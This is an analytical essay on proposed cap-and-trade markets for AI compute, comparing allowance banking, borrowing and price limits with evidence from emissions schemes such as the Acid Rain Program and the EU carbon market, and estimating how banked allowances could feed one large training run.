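# Banking, borrowing and price controls in tradeable compute allowance markets

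## How a compute allowance market would work and what it would cap

Cap-and-trade lets a government limit the total amount of an activity while companies decide among themselves how much each one does. A regulator sets a total for a period (the cap), divides it into allowances that companies can buy and sell, and requires each company to hand in enough allowances to cover its activity. The European Union has run such a market for greenhouse gases since 2005. Several 2026 proposals would create a similar one for compute, the work that chips do when developers train and run AI models. No government has adopted any of these proposals, so nobody has traded a compute allowance yet.

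Compute appeals to regulators because they can find it. Chips are physical objects that come from a very concentrated supply chain and use a lot of electricity. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to copy, and one company's use of them leaves no less for others.

The basic unit is the operation, one arithmetic step by a chip (specialists write FLOP, for floating-point operation). A training run is the continuous computation that produces or further trains one model. The largest runs need so many operations that the counts are written as powers of ten (10^27 is a one followed by 27 zeros). An operation allowance is a tradeable right to perform a stated number of operations.

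### From issue to surrender

The example market is hypothetical and has only four participants, all developers. Its figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic easy and describe no real company. Each year the regulator issues every developer allowances for 2×10^27 operations, so the cap is 8×10^27 operations. If one allowance covers 10^24 operations, each developer receives 2,000 allowances.

The regulator creates an allowance as an entry in a register, with a serial number and a vintage (the year it is issued for, say 2030). It credits the allowance to Developer B, which may have bought it at auction or received it free. Regulators who give allowances away mostly use grandfathering or benchmarking. Under grandfathering, a company receives a fraction of its own past use, and the regulator lowers the fraction over time. Under benchmarking, a company receives allowances in proportion to its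 output, at the rate an efficient producer would need.

In March, developer B expects to earn perhaps $1 million from its last 10^24 operations. Developer A is short of allowances and expects to earn $3 million from another 10^24. A pays B $2 million for the allowance, the regulator records the transfer in the register, and each company is $1 million better off. The total number of operations allowed under the cap doesn't change. This is the economic case for trading, and it doesn't depend on how B got the allowance. Even if B received it for free, using it means giving up the money B could have made by selling it.

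A then does its computing, and somebody has to measure it. Christoph, in the February 2026 World Economic Forum essay *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud providers already track use to the GPU-hour (one hour of work by one AI chip). Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a fuller record for a different kind of rule. Each AI company would log the type, user, kind of chip and hours for every workload, and an independent auditor would check the company's disclosures. The regulator can convert hours into operations if it knows how fast the chips are and how busy they were.

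When the compliance period ends, usually after a year, A reports its total and surrenders one allowance for every 10^24 operations. The regulator cancels these allowances, including the one that began with B. If A has done more computing than its allowances cover, it pays a penalty, which has to be well above the price of an allowance, or A would pay it instead of buying allowances.

Four further rules determine what happens if nobody wants the allowance in 2030, or if everybody wants one at once and the price rises sharply. Emissions markets have combined these rules in different ways. Banking lets a holder keep an unused allowance for a later compliance period. Borrowing lets a holder use an allowance of a future vintage now. Price limits are a ceiling, at which the regulator sells extra allowances, and a floor, below which it will not sell any. A market stability reserve withholds or releases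 allowances according to how many are in circulation.

(None of this should be confused with futures on compute, which the exchange operator CME Group has been planning, as Transformer's *Will bets on price of compute help or harm AI economy* reports. Those contracts would let traders bet on the price of chip time. They put no limit on how much of it anyone uses.)

### The proposals and their units

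Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, would cap only the compute used in high-stakes training runs. The regulator would decide which runs count, using compute thresholds and other signals of capability, and cap their combined compute over a given period. Developers would need permits, counted in units of compute, so these are operation allowances with a narrow scope.

Unusually, independent evaluators raise or lower the number of permits a developer owes per unit of compute, based on its safeguards and how easily others could misuse its model. For example, if two developers each plan a run of 10^27 operations and receive multipliers of 0.8 and 1.5 (invented figures, since Christoph gives none), the more careful one surrenders permits for 0.8×10^27 operations and the other for 1.5×10^27. At $2 million per 10^24 operations, the difference is $1.4 billion, enough to fund a lot of safety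 testing.

As a side effect, the cap no longer fixes the number of operations. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.8, a cap of 8×10^27 weighted units would cover 10^28 real operations. Whether that is a fault depends on how far one trusts the evaluations. Christoph worries more that regulators would have to define "high-stakes" and that developers might split a workload into pieces that each stay under the threshold.

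Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *Position: We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, leave training alone altogether. They released the paper in January 2026 and revised it in May. Their cap covers only inference, the running of finished models to answer users' requests, because they think that a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and would damage research. Their allowances are units of electrical power, which each company turns into operations at its own level of efficiency. The regulator gives them away by benchmarking, with this formula for each company:

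A = O × B × C

A is the company's allocation. O is its output, which for AI means the number of operations it uses. The EU takes a rolling average of output over two years. B is the benchmark, the power per operation that the regulator regards as efficient. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator might raise for a company that runs on hydropower or lower for one that broke the rules the year before. A company whose chips need E units of power per operation can then perform F = A / E operations.

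Combining the two formulas gives F = O × C × (B / E). A company that needs 20% less power per operation than the benchmark can perform 1.25 times its usual number of operations, and may sell the surplus. One that needs 25% more can perform only 0.8 times its usual number, and must buy allowances, cut back or get more efficient chips.

Under the combined formula, if B and E fall together, B / E stays the same and so does F. Companies use less energy per operation but perform just as many operations. Bornstein and Bedi, however, expect the total number of operations to fall along with the benchmark, which they expect to fall each year as companies become more efficient. The formula also doesn't fix a total in advance. In the emissions schemes it comes from, allocations follow output, so a growing industry gets more allowances. A regulator who wanted a firm cap would have to scale down every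 company's allocation to fit it.

Their main theoretical result is that companies under cap-and-trade use fewer operations, and it comes from a model of one company in one year. The company performs x operations. More operations mean a smaller error in its AI model, with diminishing returns, and each operation costs an amount a for electricity, cooling and so on. The company chooses x to make this as large as possible:

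−x^(−k) − ax

Here k governs how quickly the error shrinks. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under cap-and-trade the company can also sell y operations' worth of allowances at a price b (a negative y means that it buys), as long as x + y stays within F. That adds by to its payoff. Each operation now costs the company a in running costs plus b in lost sales, and the best choice becomes:

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

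This is smaller than before whenever b is above zero. With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.1, the company's use drops from 10 units to about 3. The company also gains financially if its free allocation is more than about 4.6 units, which fits their finding that a large enough allocation can leave a company better off than with no scheme.

The algebra is right, but its result depends entirely on an assumed price. If four identical companies with the same numbers each get allowances for 10 units, then at a price of 0.1 each wants to use 3 and sell 7, and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10. To keep the price above zero, the regulator must issue fewer allowances than the companies would otherwise use. If each company gets 5, for instance, it will choose to use exactly 5 at a price of 0.03. The cap therefore determines the size of the total cut, which trading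 only divides among the companies.

Bornstein and Bedi let companies bank unused allowances for future years, but they leave banking out of their model because the model covers a single year. This omission can have a large effect on how many allowances companies sell. In a one-year model, an allowance is worth nothing after the year ends, so a company sells every one it doesn't use. A company that could bank its allowances would compare today's price with the price it expects next year, and might sell none.

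Plan A caps the production of hardware rather than training or inference. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026) sets it out as a detailed scenario in which the United States and China together delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) from 2030 to 2040. On the *AI 2040* website, the AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do.

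In the scenario, the countries that join the agreement limit growth in their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. Governments auction permits for this capacity and spend the proceeds on a dividend for citizens, according to a blog post on the plan, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. Each capacity permit is a tradeable right to build or own a stated amount of computing hardware. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing hardware equal to 5 billion H100s (an Nvidia AI chip), and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

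Accounts of the growth limit differ. The fourfold figure is the scenario's own wording, but Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of a podcast episode about the plan, give one doubling a year. Over three years, annual doubling multiplies a quantity by 8 and annual quadrupling multiplies it by 64. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A holds cap-and-trade for consumer chips in reserve in case production of consumer hardware heads for roughly twice its current level. Another option, instead of cap-and-trade or alongside it, is to redesign the chips so that they are useless for AI training.

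There is little to compare on the four rules. Bornstein and Bedi permit banking without conditions. Christoph mentions neither banking nor borrowing, and proposes no price limit or reserve. As of late 2026, no known compute scheme specifies borrowing, a price ceiling, a price floor or a reserve. If one exists, it is most likely in Plan A's long supplements on economics and compute. Whether a Plan A permit would lapse if its buyer built nothing that year seems to be an important open question.

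### What a cap might be for

How much it matters that allowances can move between years depends on why the government wanted a cap.

One reason is energy. The International Energy Agency, whose figures Christoph cites, estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and could pass 945 by 2030, about as much as Japan uses. Bornstein and Bedi base their argument largely on this and on the trouble smaller companies and universities have paying for compute. The timing of the computing matters little for emissions, because the total over the years is what counts. A data centre that uses a given amount of gas-fired power next year instead of this year causes about the same carbon dioxide emissions.

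A government might instead want to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. This is the purpose of Plan A. Timing is nearly all that matters for this goal, so the policy succeeds if a developer puts off an operation for five years, even if it eventually happens. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of pace, because training methods improve. Progress depends more closely on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of current methods. If methods became twice as efficient in a year, an unchanged cap of 8×10^27 operations would allow as much progress as 1.6×10^28 operations would have the year before.

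AI development could also be slowed without a market, by limiting how each company divides its compute, as the AI Futures Project's more recent proposals would do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American companies should spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish, which leaves 5% for everything else. Larsen and Dean, writing in November, would limit the share that goes into making models more capable. In their example disclosure, this work takes 64% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway in which AI systems speed up AI research) by a year, which they think would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover by AI. Limiting shares doesn't fix the total amount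 of computing, because a company that doubles its chips may also double the computing it does under the limit.

The remaining purpose is to prevent particular runs, those that might produce a model which its developer cannot control or which could do great harm in the wrong hands. For that purpose the annual total hardly matters. Developers in the example market could spend the whole cap of 8×10^27 operations on eighty runs of 10^26 or on a single run, and the regulator would record the same total. A flat ban is the more obvious tool. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, on which Andrea Miotti worked, bans the development of AI systems above a compute limit, and a developer cannot pay to exceed it. Christoph's permits are also aimed at dangerous runs, but they only make such runs more expensive, and a developer with enough money can still pay. His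 scheme, as he describes it, would not stop one developer from buying up most of the permits for a single run.

### Operations, hardware and the single run

To see what each kind of limit does to a single run, the example market needs some hardware. Give each of the four developers 500,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they manage 40% of that speed (this share is their utilisation). Then each developer has:

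500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2×10^20 operations a second

That makes about 1.7×10^25 operations a day and 6.3×10^27 a year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A developer in the example market would reach that threshold in about 14 hours.

Its allowances, for 2×10^27 operations, cover about 116 days of computing at this rate. The cap therefore binds, because the chips could do more than three times as many operations in a year as the allowances permit. For the rest of the year, the chips must sit idle or do work the cap doesn't cover, such as serving customers if the cap applies only to training.

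But the allowances limit only the year's total. The developer may train twenty models with 10^26 operations each, or a single model with 2×10^27. If it also buys a little over 70% of the other three developers' allowances, it can run all its chips on one model all year and reach 6.3×10^27 operations, more than three times its own allocation. The four developers together would still be within the cap, and each would surrender enough allowances to cover its compute, through ordinary trading without banking or borrowing.

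A capacity permit limits the rate of computing. A developer allowed to own at most 500,000 chips cannot exceed 2×10^20 operations a second on its own hardware. But the size of a run is the rate multiplied by the time, so the same permit allows 1.7×10^27 operations in a hundred days and 5.2×10^27 in three hundred. Unless the regulator forbids it, the developer could also rent chips from a competitor, or two developers could pool theirs and double the rate.

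Hardware also lasts. A surrendered operation allowance is gone, whereas a chip that a developer builds under this year's permit will still be computing next year, alongside the chips from next year's permits. If the stock of chips in the example market grew fourfold a year, each developer would have 8 million of them after two years, and a hundred-day run would have grown from 1.7×10^27 operations to 2.8×10^28, every chip of it with a permit. (This accumulated hardware is also what makes a breakdown of Plan A's agreement dangerous.)

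The two instruments also differ in how a regulator enforces them and in the incentives they give developers. To enforce operation allowances, the regulator must know what the chips are doing all year round. Capacity permits are easier to enforce because it can count chips at the factory and in the data centre, but it then doesn't know what they compute. A company that pays for each operation has a reason to find methods that need fewer of them, while one that has already paid for a chip and its permit wants to keep the chip busy day and night.

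To limit the size of a training run directly, the regulator would need a separate per-run limit, which sets a maximum number of operations for one run however many allowances the developer holds. It would also have to decide when further training of the same model after a pause counts as part of the first run and when it counts as a new run.

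## Why emissions markets allow banking, and what it has done

Banking is the most common of the four rules. Hasegawa and Salant (2015), in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, reproduce a comparison of nine American and European schemes, eight of which expressly let firms keep unused allowances for later. The only one that expressly allowed borrowing was a climate bill that passed the US House of Representatives but never became law.

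Economists like banking because it makes a cap cheaper to meet. They developed this argument for pollution markets, where each additional ton of emissions usually costs firms more to avoid than the one before.

### How saving lowers the cost

A hypothetical group of power stations would emit 100 tons a year without regulation. Avoiding the first ton costs them $1, the second $2, and so on up to $40 for the fortieth, so avoiding all forty costs about $800 (half the square of the number of tons). The regulator issues 80 allowances this year and 38 next year. The interest rate is 5%.

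If allowances expire at the end of the year, the firms avoid 20 tons this year and 62 next year. An allowance therefore costs $20 in December and $62 in January, and anyone who could keep one over the new year would triple their money. If the regulator permits banking, firms cut more than they have to this year and save the spare allowances. This raises the price now, because allowances are scarcer, and lowers it next year, when firms use the saved allowances. Firms stop saving more when next year's price is only 5% above this year's, since they could then earn as much from a bank account.

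| | Without banking | With banking |
|---|---|---|
| Tons avoided, this year and next | 20 and 62 | 40 and 42 |
| Allowance price | $20 and $62 | $40 and $42 |
| Tons emitted | 80 and 38 | 60 and 58 |
| Total cost in today's money | $2,030 | $1,640 |

The firms emit 118 tons over the two years either way, but with banking they spend about a fifth less.

The same reasoning applies over many years. Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, showed that firms are willing to hold allowances if the price rises at the rate of interest, but not if it rises more slowly. The price can't be expected to rise faster for long, because firms would buy more allowances to hold, pushing up today's price. So while firms hold banked allowances, the price should rise at about the rate of interest. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling,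 who derived it in 1931 for mines and oil wells. Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, found the same rule in a model where firms can borrow allowances as well as bank them.

Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, writes the condition for two neighbouring years in a form close to this:

m₂ = (1 + r) × m₁ − λ

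Here m₁ and m₂ are the costs of avoiding one more ton this year and next year, and r is the interest rate. The last term, λ, is zero as long as firms carry some allowances over. It can be positive only when they carry none, and when it is positive, the price rises more slowly than the interest rate or even falls. This would happen if the two caps in the example came in the opposite order, 38 and then 80. Firms would want to use next year's allowances early, so permission to save allowances would not help them.

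Schennach also works out how long a bank lasts when a loose cap is followed by a tight one. The price rises at the rate of interest until it reaches the level that the tight cap would produce on its own, which is when the bank runs out. Two conditions determine the starting price and that date. Firms must use every allowance issued over the banking period within that period, and emissions can't jump when it ends. The total number of allowances the regulator issues during the loose phase matters, but their timing doesn't, provided firms always have enough for the current year.

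All of this applies to compute if the cost of avoiding an operation includes the profit the developer gives up by not performing it. In the earlier trade, developer B sold an allowance to developer A for $2 million. Suppose that B can bank the allowance, expects a price of $3 million next year and could earn 10% on its money elsewhere. The banked allowance is then worth about $2.7 million today, so B should turn down A's $2 million.

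Schennach assumes that changes in demand never make the cost of avoiding a ton of emissions rise faster than the interest rate, so firms in her model save allowances only because the cap is about to tighten. That is reasonable for electricity, where forecasters in the early 1990s expected demand to grow by 1.5% to 2.5% a year. But demand for AI compute can grow far faster. If developers expect each operation to be worth much more in a year or two, they might build up a large bank of allowances even under a cap that never changes.

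### When the timing matters

The table above includes what firms spend but not the harm from pollution. Leaving out the harm is fair if it depends only on total accumulated emissions, as is nearly true for carbon dioxide, much of which stays in the air for a very long time.

For other pollutants, the harm depends on how much firms emit at a given time. Hasegawa and Salant describe Kling and Rubin's 1997 argument that, in this case, the emissions path that costs firms least will almost surely not be the best one for society. It could even be worse than no regulation. In the simplest case, where costs and damages are the same every year, emissions should stay level. But unrestricted banking and borrowing make the allowance price rise at the rate of interest, so firms emit more in early years and less in later ones.

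Banking can lower or raise the highest annual emissions, depending on why firms bank allowances. In the table they bank because the cap is about to tighten, and banking lowers the highest annual emissions from 80 tons to 60. Now suppose that the cap stays at 60 tons in both years, but demand grows so that without regulation the power stations would emit 80 tons this year and 122 next year. Without banking they must again avoid 20 tons and then 62, so costs and prices are the same as before. With banking they again avoid 40 and 42, and save the same $390. But they emit 40 tons in the first year and 80 in the second, a third more than the annual cap. If a year's damage in dollars equals the square of its emissions in tons, banking adds about $670 of damage in today's money, which is more than the firms save.

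A compute market would probably look more like this second case, because growing demand would be a main reason to save.

Kling and Rubin would remedy this by letting banked allowances grow or shrink. If a saved allowance grew by 5% a year, and firms could earn 5% elsewhere, they would be willing to hold it even if the price stayed flat. Emissions could then stay level in the simple case. A regulator worried about a later peak in emissions would instead want saved allowances to shrink, so that one saved today covers less in future.

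The premise fits a compute cap best when the cap's purpose is to reduce carbon dioxide from data centres. Strain on the power grid does depend on the rate of use, but a data centre can't draw more power than its equipment can use, however many allowances its owner has saved.

The premise fails if the government wants to slow AI development. Banking helps at first, because saving an operation delays its use. But if training methods double in efficiency every year, an operation saved for two years can do as much as four can today, so banking raises the total effective compute under the same cap. Whether the delay is worth the extra compute depends on how much safety research gets done in the meantime.

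The premise that using less in one year makes up for using more in a later one is least suited to a cap meant to prevent dangerous training runs. Banking lets a developer with enough chips and time use several years' allowances on one run, and no amount of unused compute in earlier years makes up for a model that its developer can't control.

### The Acid Rain bank

The best evidence on how firms bank comes from the US Acid Rain Program, which capped sulphur dioxide from power stations. Phase I began in 1995 and applied to 263 of the dirtiest generating units. Phase II began in 2000, tightened the limits on those units and raised the number covered to more than 2,000. An allowance permitted one ton of emissions. Its owner could save it for any later year, but nobody could borrow allowances from future years.

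According to Ellerman and Montero's *The Temporal Efficiency of SO2 Emissions Trading*, the government issued 38.1 million allowances during Phase I and firms used 26.4 million. They banked the other 11.65 million, about 30% of the total and roughly a year and a half's supply. If developers in the example market saved the same share for five years, they would bank 1.2×10^28 operations.

Firms built up this bank by cutting emissions far more than the law required. A later version of the paper, *The Efficiency and Robustness of Allowance Banking in the U.S. Acid Rain Program* (Ellerman and Montero, 2005), estimates that the Phase I units would have emitted about 48 million tons without the programme. The cap required them to cut 10 million tons, and they cut about 21 million.

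When Phase II began, firms drew down their banked allowances gradually, using 3.7 million from 2000 to 2002, about a third of the bank. (The annual figures elsewhere in the paper, 1.25, 1.06 and 0.90 million, add up to only 3.2 million.) Emissions did not surge in 2000. This fits the theory, because a firm that used all its banked allowances in one year would have given up the gain from rising prices on every one of them.

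Many observers thought firms had saved too many allowances, including Ellerman and Montero before they did this study. To check, they simulated the bank firms would have built if they had all minimised their costs. The real bank closely matched a simulation in which firms discounted the future at 4% a year after inflation and expected their uncontrolled emissions to grow by 0.65% a year. Both numbers were plausible in the mid-1990s. Safe government bonds paid about 3.5% after inflation, and the growth figure came from an official forecast.

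The match was worse after 2000. With unchanged expectations, firms should have drawn down 1.71, 1.60 and 1.48 million allowances in the three years, far more than they did. Falling interest rates explain some of the gap. For the rest, Ellerman and Montero point to changed expectations, which they couldn't observe directly. Natural gas had become expensive, so power companies could expect to burn more coal. Members of Congress had also proposed cutting the cap by about two thirds, which gave firms that expected a much tighter cap good reason to keep their allowances.

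Luck played a part in this record too. Before the programme began, an informed estimate of the Phase I price was $250. At the first official auction, in March 1993, the price was $131, and by early 1996 it had fallen to just under $70. One reason was that railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from the western states cheaper to deliver to the Midwest, so emissions there were falling anyway. Meanwhile, firms had already paid for scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Scrubbers accounted for almost half of the early cuts, and firms can't easily reverse the decision to buy them.

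Ellerman and Montero think the bank was not an accident of cheap coal and sunk investments, because firms could adjust enough by cancelling plans to switch to cleaner coal and reviving them when prices recovered. In their simulations, the bank at the end of Phase I stayed between 11.06 and 12.14 million allowances even when uncontrolled emissions started 20% higher or lower than expected.

They also warn that this stability came from an unusual feature of the programme. Phase I units produced 57% of uncontrolled emissions but could supply about 83% of the cuts. There is no reason to expect a compute scheme to share that feature, so its regulator shouldn't count on forecasting the bank accurately. Even for sulphur dioxide, forecasts of the Phase I bank ranged from 2 million to 15 million allowances.

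The discount rate for sulphur allowances may not carry over to compute either. Returns on sulphur allowances were almost uncorrelated with the stock market, so Ellerman and Montero could treat them as nearly riskless for an investor with a diversified portfolio. The price of a compute allowance would probably rise and fall with the value of AI companies, which now make up a large part of the stock market. Investors would want a higher return for holding it, and so would bank less than power companies did for the same expected rise in price.

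### What happened where allowances expired

Howison and Schwarz (2012), in *Risk-Neutral Pricing of Financial Instruments in Emission Markets*, model a market with a single compliance period, so firms can't save allowances for later. On the last day, a spare allowance is worthless, while a firm that is short must pay a penalty for every uncovered ton. As the deadline nears, the price therefore moves towards zero if there are too many allowances and towards the penalty if there are too few.

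In the first phase of the EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, governments gave firms almost all their allowances for free. Firms could save allowances from one year to the next within the phase but couldn't carry them into the second phase, which began in 2008. Towards the end of the first phase, it became clear that there were more allowances than emissions, and the price fell to zero (Chassagneux, Chotai and Crisan, 2020, *Modelling Multi-Period Carbon Markets Using Singular Forward Backward SDEs*).

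The price fell all the way to zero because firms could not carry allowances over, but the surplus came from a cap that was too loose. With banking, firms would have kept the spare allowances for the second phase and the price would have stayed above zero. They would also have emitted more in the second phase. The expiry date did some good, because it confined the effects of the regulator's error, made with poor information, to the trial period. From the second phase on, the EU let firms carry allowances forward, and by the late 2010s it was using a reserve to reduce a large surplus.

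A compute regulator could easily make the same mistake. In its first year it would have no past measurements of how many operations developers perform, and developers hoping for free allowances would have a strong incentive to overstate that number. The regulator might reasonably let allowances from the first year or two expire, and permit banking once it has audited figures.

In Southern California, by contrast, the price rose. RECLAIM, the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, covers nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide around Los Angeles and has no general right to bank. Permits come in two overlapping annual cycles, so a firm can shift its use by some months but can't build up savings over several years. In 2000 the price of a permit for nitrogen oxides rose roughly tenfold, from a few thousand dollars a ton to tens of thousands. The following year, the regulator took the large power producers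 out of the general market.

The immediate cause was California's electricity crisis, when the region's older power stations ran far more than usual and needed more permits. Many firms had put off installing pollution controls because permits were plentiful in the scheme's early years, and they couldn't install them quickly. Banking would have helped by letting firms save some of the cheap permits from those years.

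Firms in the Acid Rain market went through the same crisis with more than a year's supply of allowances saved. Ellerman and Montero think California's troubles made firms expect to need more sulphur allowances, because expensive gas makes coal more attractive. Yet the average monthly price stayed between $159 and $208 in 2001. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of banking, because the Acid Rain market covered the whole country while RECLAIM's power stations were at the centre of the crisis. Still, a tenfold price rise is hard to imagine in a market where firms have saved allowances.

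### The case for banking compute

If allowances expire, developers have a deadline for using them. Suppose a developer in the example market reaches December with a quarter of its annual allowances left, enough for 5×10^26 operations. Running all its chips would use these up in about 29 days, so it has time to do so before the year ends, or it can sell them to somebody who will use them. A regulator that wants less computing now should prefer that the developer save them for later. Ellerman and Montero describe the same danger in the sulphur market. If a new law had cancelled old allowances, firms would have rushed to use them, and emissions would have risen in the last years of the old cap.

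Banking also suits the way developers train models. A training run can last for months, and faulty hardware or a change of plan can delay it. Without banking, a developer whose run slips from November to February loses the allowances it had set aside and must find new ones, perhaps just when its competitors need them too. To avoid this, it might start the run before its safety tests are ready, a pressure that banking removes by letting it keep its allowances.

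Banking would also make prices steadier. When allowances are cheap, people who expect them to become scarcer buy and save them, which keeps the price from falling as far. *Optimal Management of Markets for Bankable Emission Permits* describes this as a price floor that the market itself creates. This floor lasts only while people expect a future cap to bind. Saved allowances also soften a sudden price rise until they run out. Steadier prices make it easier for a company to decide whether research into more efficient training is worth funding, and weaken one of the arguments for abandoning the cap in a bad year.

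The political argument for banking is that anyone holding saved allowances wants the cap to last. The roughly 8 million sulphur allowances still banked at the end of 2002 were worth about $1.5 billion at the 2001 average price of $185, and repealing the programme would have made them worthless. Tightening it would make them more valuable, and the price tripled during 2004, when the government proposed a rule that would in effect cut the cap by two thirds. A compute cap would have rich and determined opponents, so it would help if some of them stood to lose a valuable asset if it were repealed.

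How far this holds for AI developers depends on why they save allowances. A company that plans to sell its allowances wants them to be scarce, but one saving for its own large training run cares much less about the price and may lobby hardest against any rule that limits how it can use what it has saved.

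## Whether banked allowances could feed a sudden large training run

With banked allowances, a developer can do more computing in one year than the regulator allocated to it for that year. Whether it can put all that computing into one model depends on its chips, because the size of a training run is:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

The largest training run a developer can legally carry out is limited by both its allowances and the amount of computation its chips can perform in the time available, and banking raises only the allowance limit.

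### The size of the burst

Suppose developer A in the example market uses half its allowances in each of three years and banks the rest. By the start of the fourth year it has saved enough for 3×10^27 operations, and the regulator issues it another 2×10^27. It can now put 5×10^27 operations into one run, which is 2.5 times its yearly allocation. Its 500,000 chips perform 2×10^20 operations a second, so the run would take about 290 days. To finish in 100 days, A would need about 1.45 million chips.

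But A could get even more allowances without banking any, by buying the other three developers' allocations for the year, which would give it the whole cap of 8×10^27. If all four developers had saved half their allowances for three years, A could buy the others' saved and current allowances and have 20×10^27.

| Allowances A uses | Operations | Time on its own 500,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
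|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, for one year | 2×10^27 | 116 days | 160,000 |
| Its own, plus three years' savings | 5×10^27 | 290 days | 400,000 |
| Everybody's, for one year | 8×10^27 | 463 days | 630,000 |
| Everybody's, plus three years' savings | 20×10^27 | 3.2 years | 1.6 million |

So a cap on yearly totals doesn't limit the size of a single run, even if the regulator bans banking. The ban lowers the theoretical maximum from 20×10^27 operations to 8×10^27, which is still four times what any one developer receives in a year.

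That maximum applies only to a run that begins and ends in the same year. Developer A could start training in early September, use up this year's allowances by the end of December, and continue the same run on next year's allowances until late April. It would reach 4×10^27 operations without banking or buying any allowances. If all four developers pooled their chips and allowances, they could reach 16×10^27 in the same eight months.

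The figures for trade are upper limits, though, and A would struggle to reach them because it would have to persuade three competitors to train nothing for a year. Their 6,000 allowances would cost $12 billion at the earlier trade's price of $2 million each, and the price would rise steeply as A bought the last of them. A can save for the burst without anyone's consent, although it gives up the $6 billion it could have earned by selling its 3,000 spare allowances. Banking therefore matters more in practice than the table suggests.

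Competition would be the main thing holding A back. For three years it would train with half as much compute as its rivals, and it might lose customers and staff to them before it could use its banked allowances.

### What better methods add

Waiting also has a benefit, because training methods improve. Suppose they become three times as efficient every year. If A had used its 10^27 spare operations in each of the first three years, they would have been worth 1, 3 and 9×10^27 operations using first-year methods, or 13×10^27 in total. In the fourth year, each operation is worth 27 first-year operations, so the 3×10^27 saved operations are worth 81×10^27. Saving them therefore gives A about six times as much effective compute as using them each year.

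If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the multiple is:

3g³ / (1 + g + g²)

This comparison between saving allowances and using them straight away overstates A's lead over its competitors, who also have the better methods. In the fourth year a competitor can still do a run of 2×10^27 operations, and A's run is only 2.5 times as large. The competitor can match A's model with an ordinary year's allowances once methods become another 2.5 times as efficient, which takes ten months if methods improve threefold a year.

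| Yearly improvement in methods | Effective compute of the savings, compared with using them when issued | Time until an ordinary allocation can match the burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.1 times | 27 months |
| 2-fold | 3.4 times | 16 months |
| 3-fold | 6.2 times | 10 months |
| 6-fold | 15 times | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 177 times | under 3 months |

Faster progress in methods makes saving allowances more rewarding but shortens the resulting lead. A fixed cap on operations would hardly slow AI development if methods really improved 60-fold a year, and banking would then be a minor part of the problem. If methods improve slowly, the cap works well, and a burst of spending from banked allowances could undo more than two years of the delay the cap was meant to bring.

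Published estimates of the rate span the full range in the table. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same range, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

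Much of the disagreement comes from how hard it is to separate better methods from more compute, since developers have had more of both every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training operations F like this:

C = k × log F + b

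Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods, and it averaged 0.168 over three families of LLaMA models. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

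However, each family contains only four models, and the estimates differ between families. The estimated yearly improvement is about 5-fold using the first LLaMA models, 4-fold using LLaMA 2 and 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error, the range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the run. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain over ten years for small models trained with about 10^16 operations could be as little as 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field as a whole. These gains are equivalent to 1.35-fold and 2.7-fold per year. If large runs benefit most from new methods, a developer saving for a large run gains more than the average rate.

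Progress is also uneven over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that 72% of the gain it measured, on a logarithmic scale, came from one change, the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A developer that banked allowances for three years might or might not benefit from a jump like that.

A also can't count on being able to use its competitors' improvements. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient while the compute used for leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, that took a little over five years, so shared methods became about 1.5 times as efficient each year. Developers' own methods varied much more, with differences of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for the same capability. If A has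 to discover its own improvements, it needs compute for experiments, so saving half its allowances could slow the progress it is waiting for.

### How developers use their compute now

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's run for Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. The burst would be ten times as large, but the compute in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 17 months. Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025, so there may already be larger runs that companies haven't disclosed.

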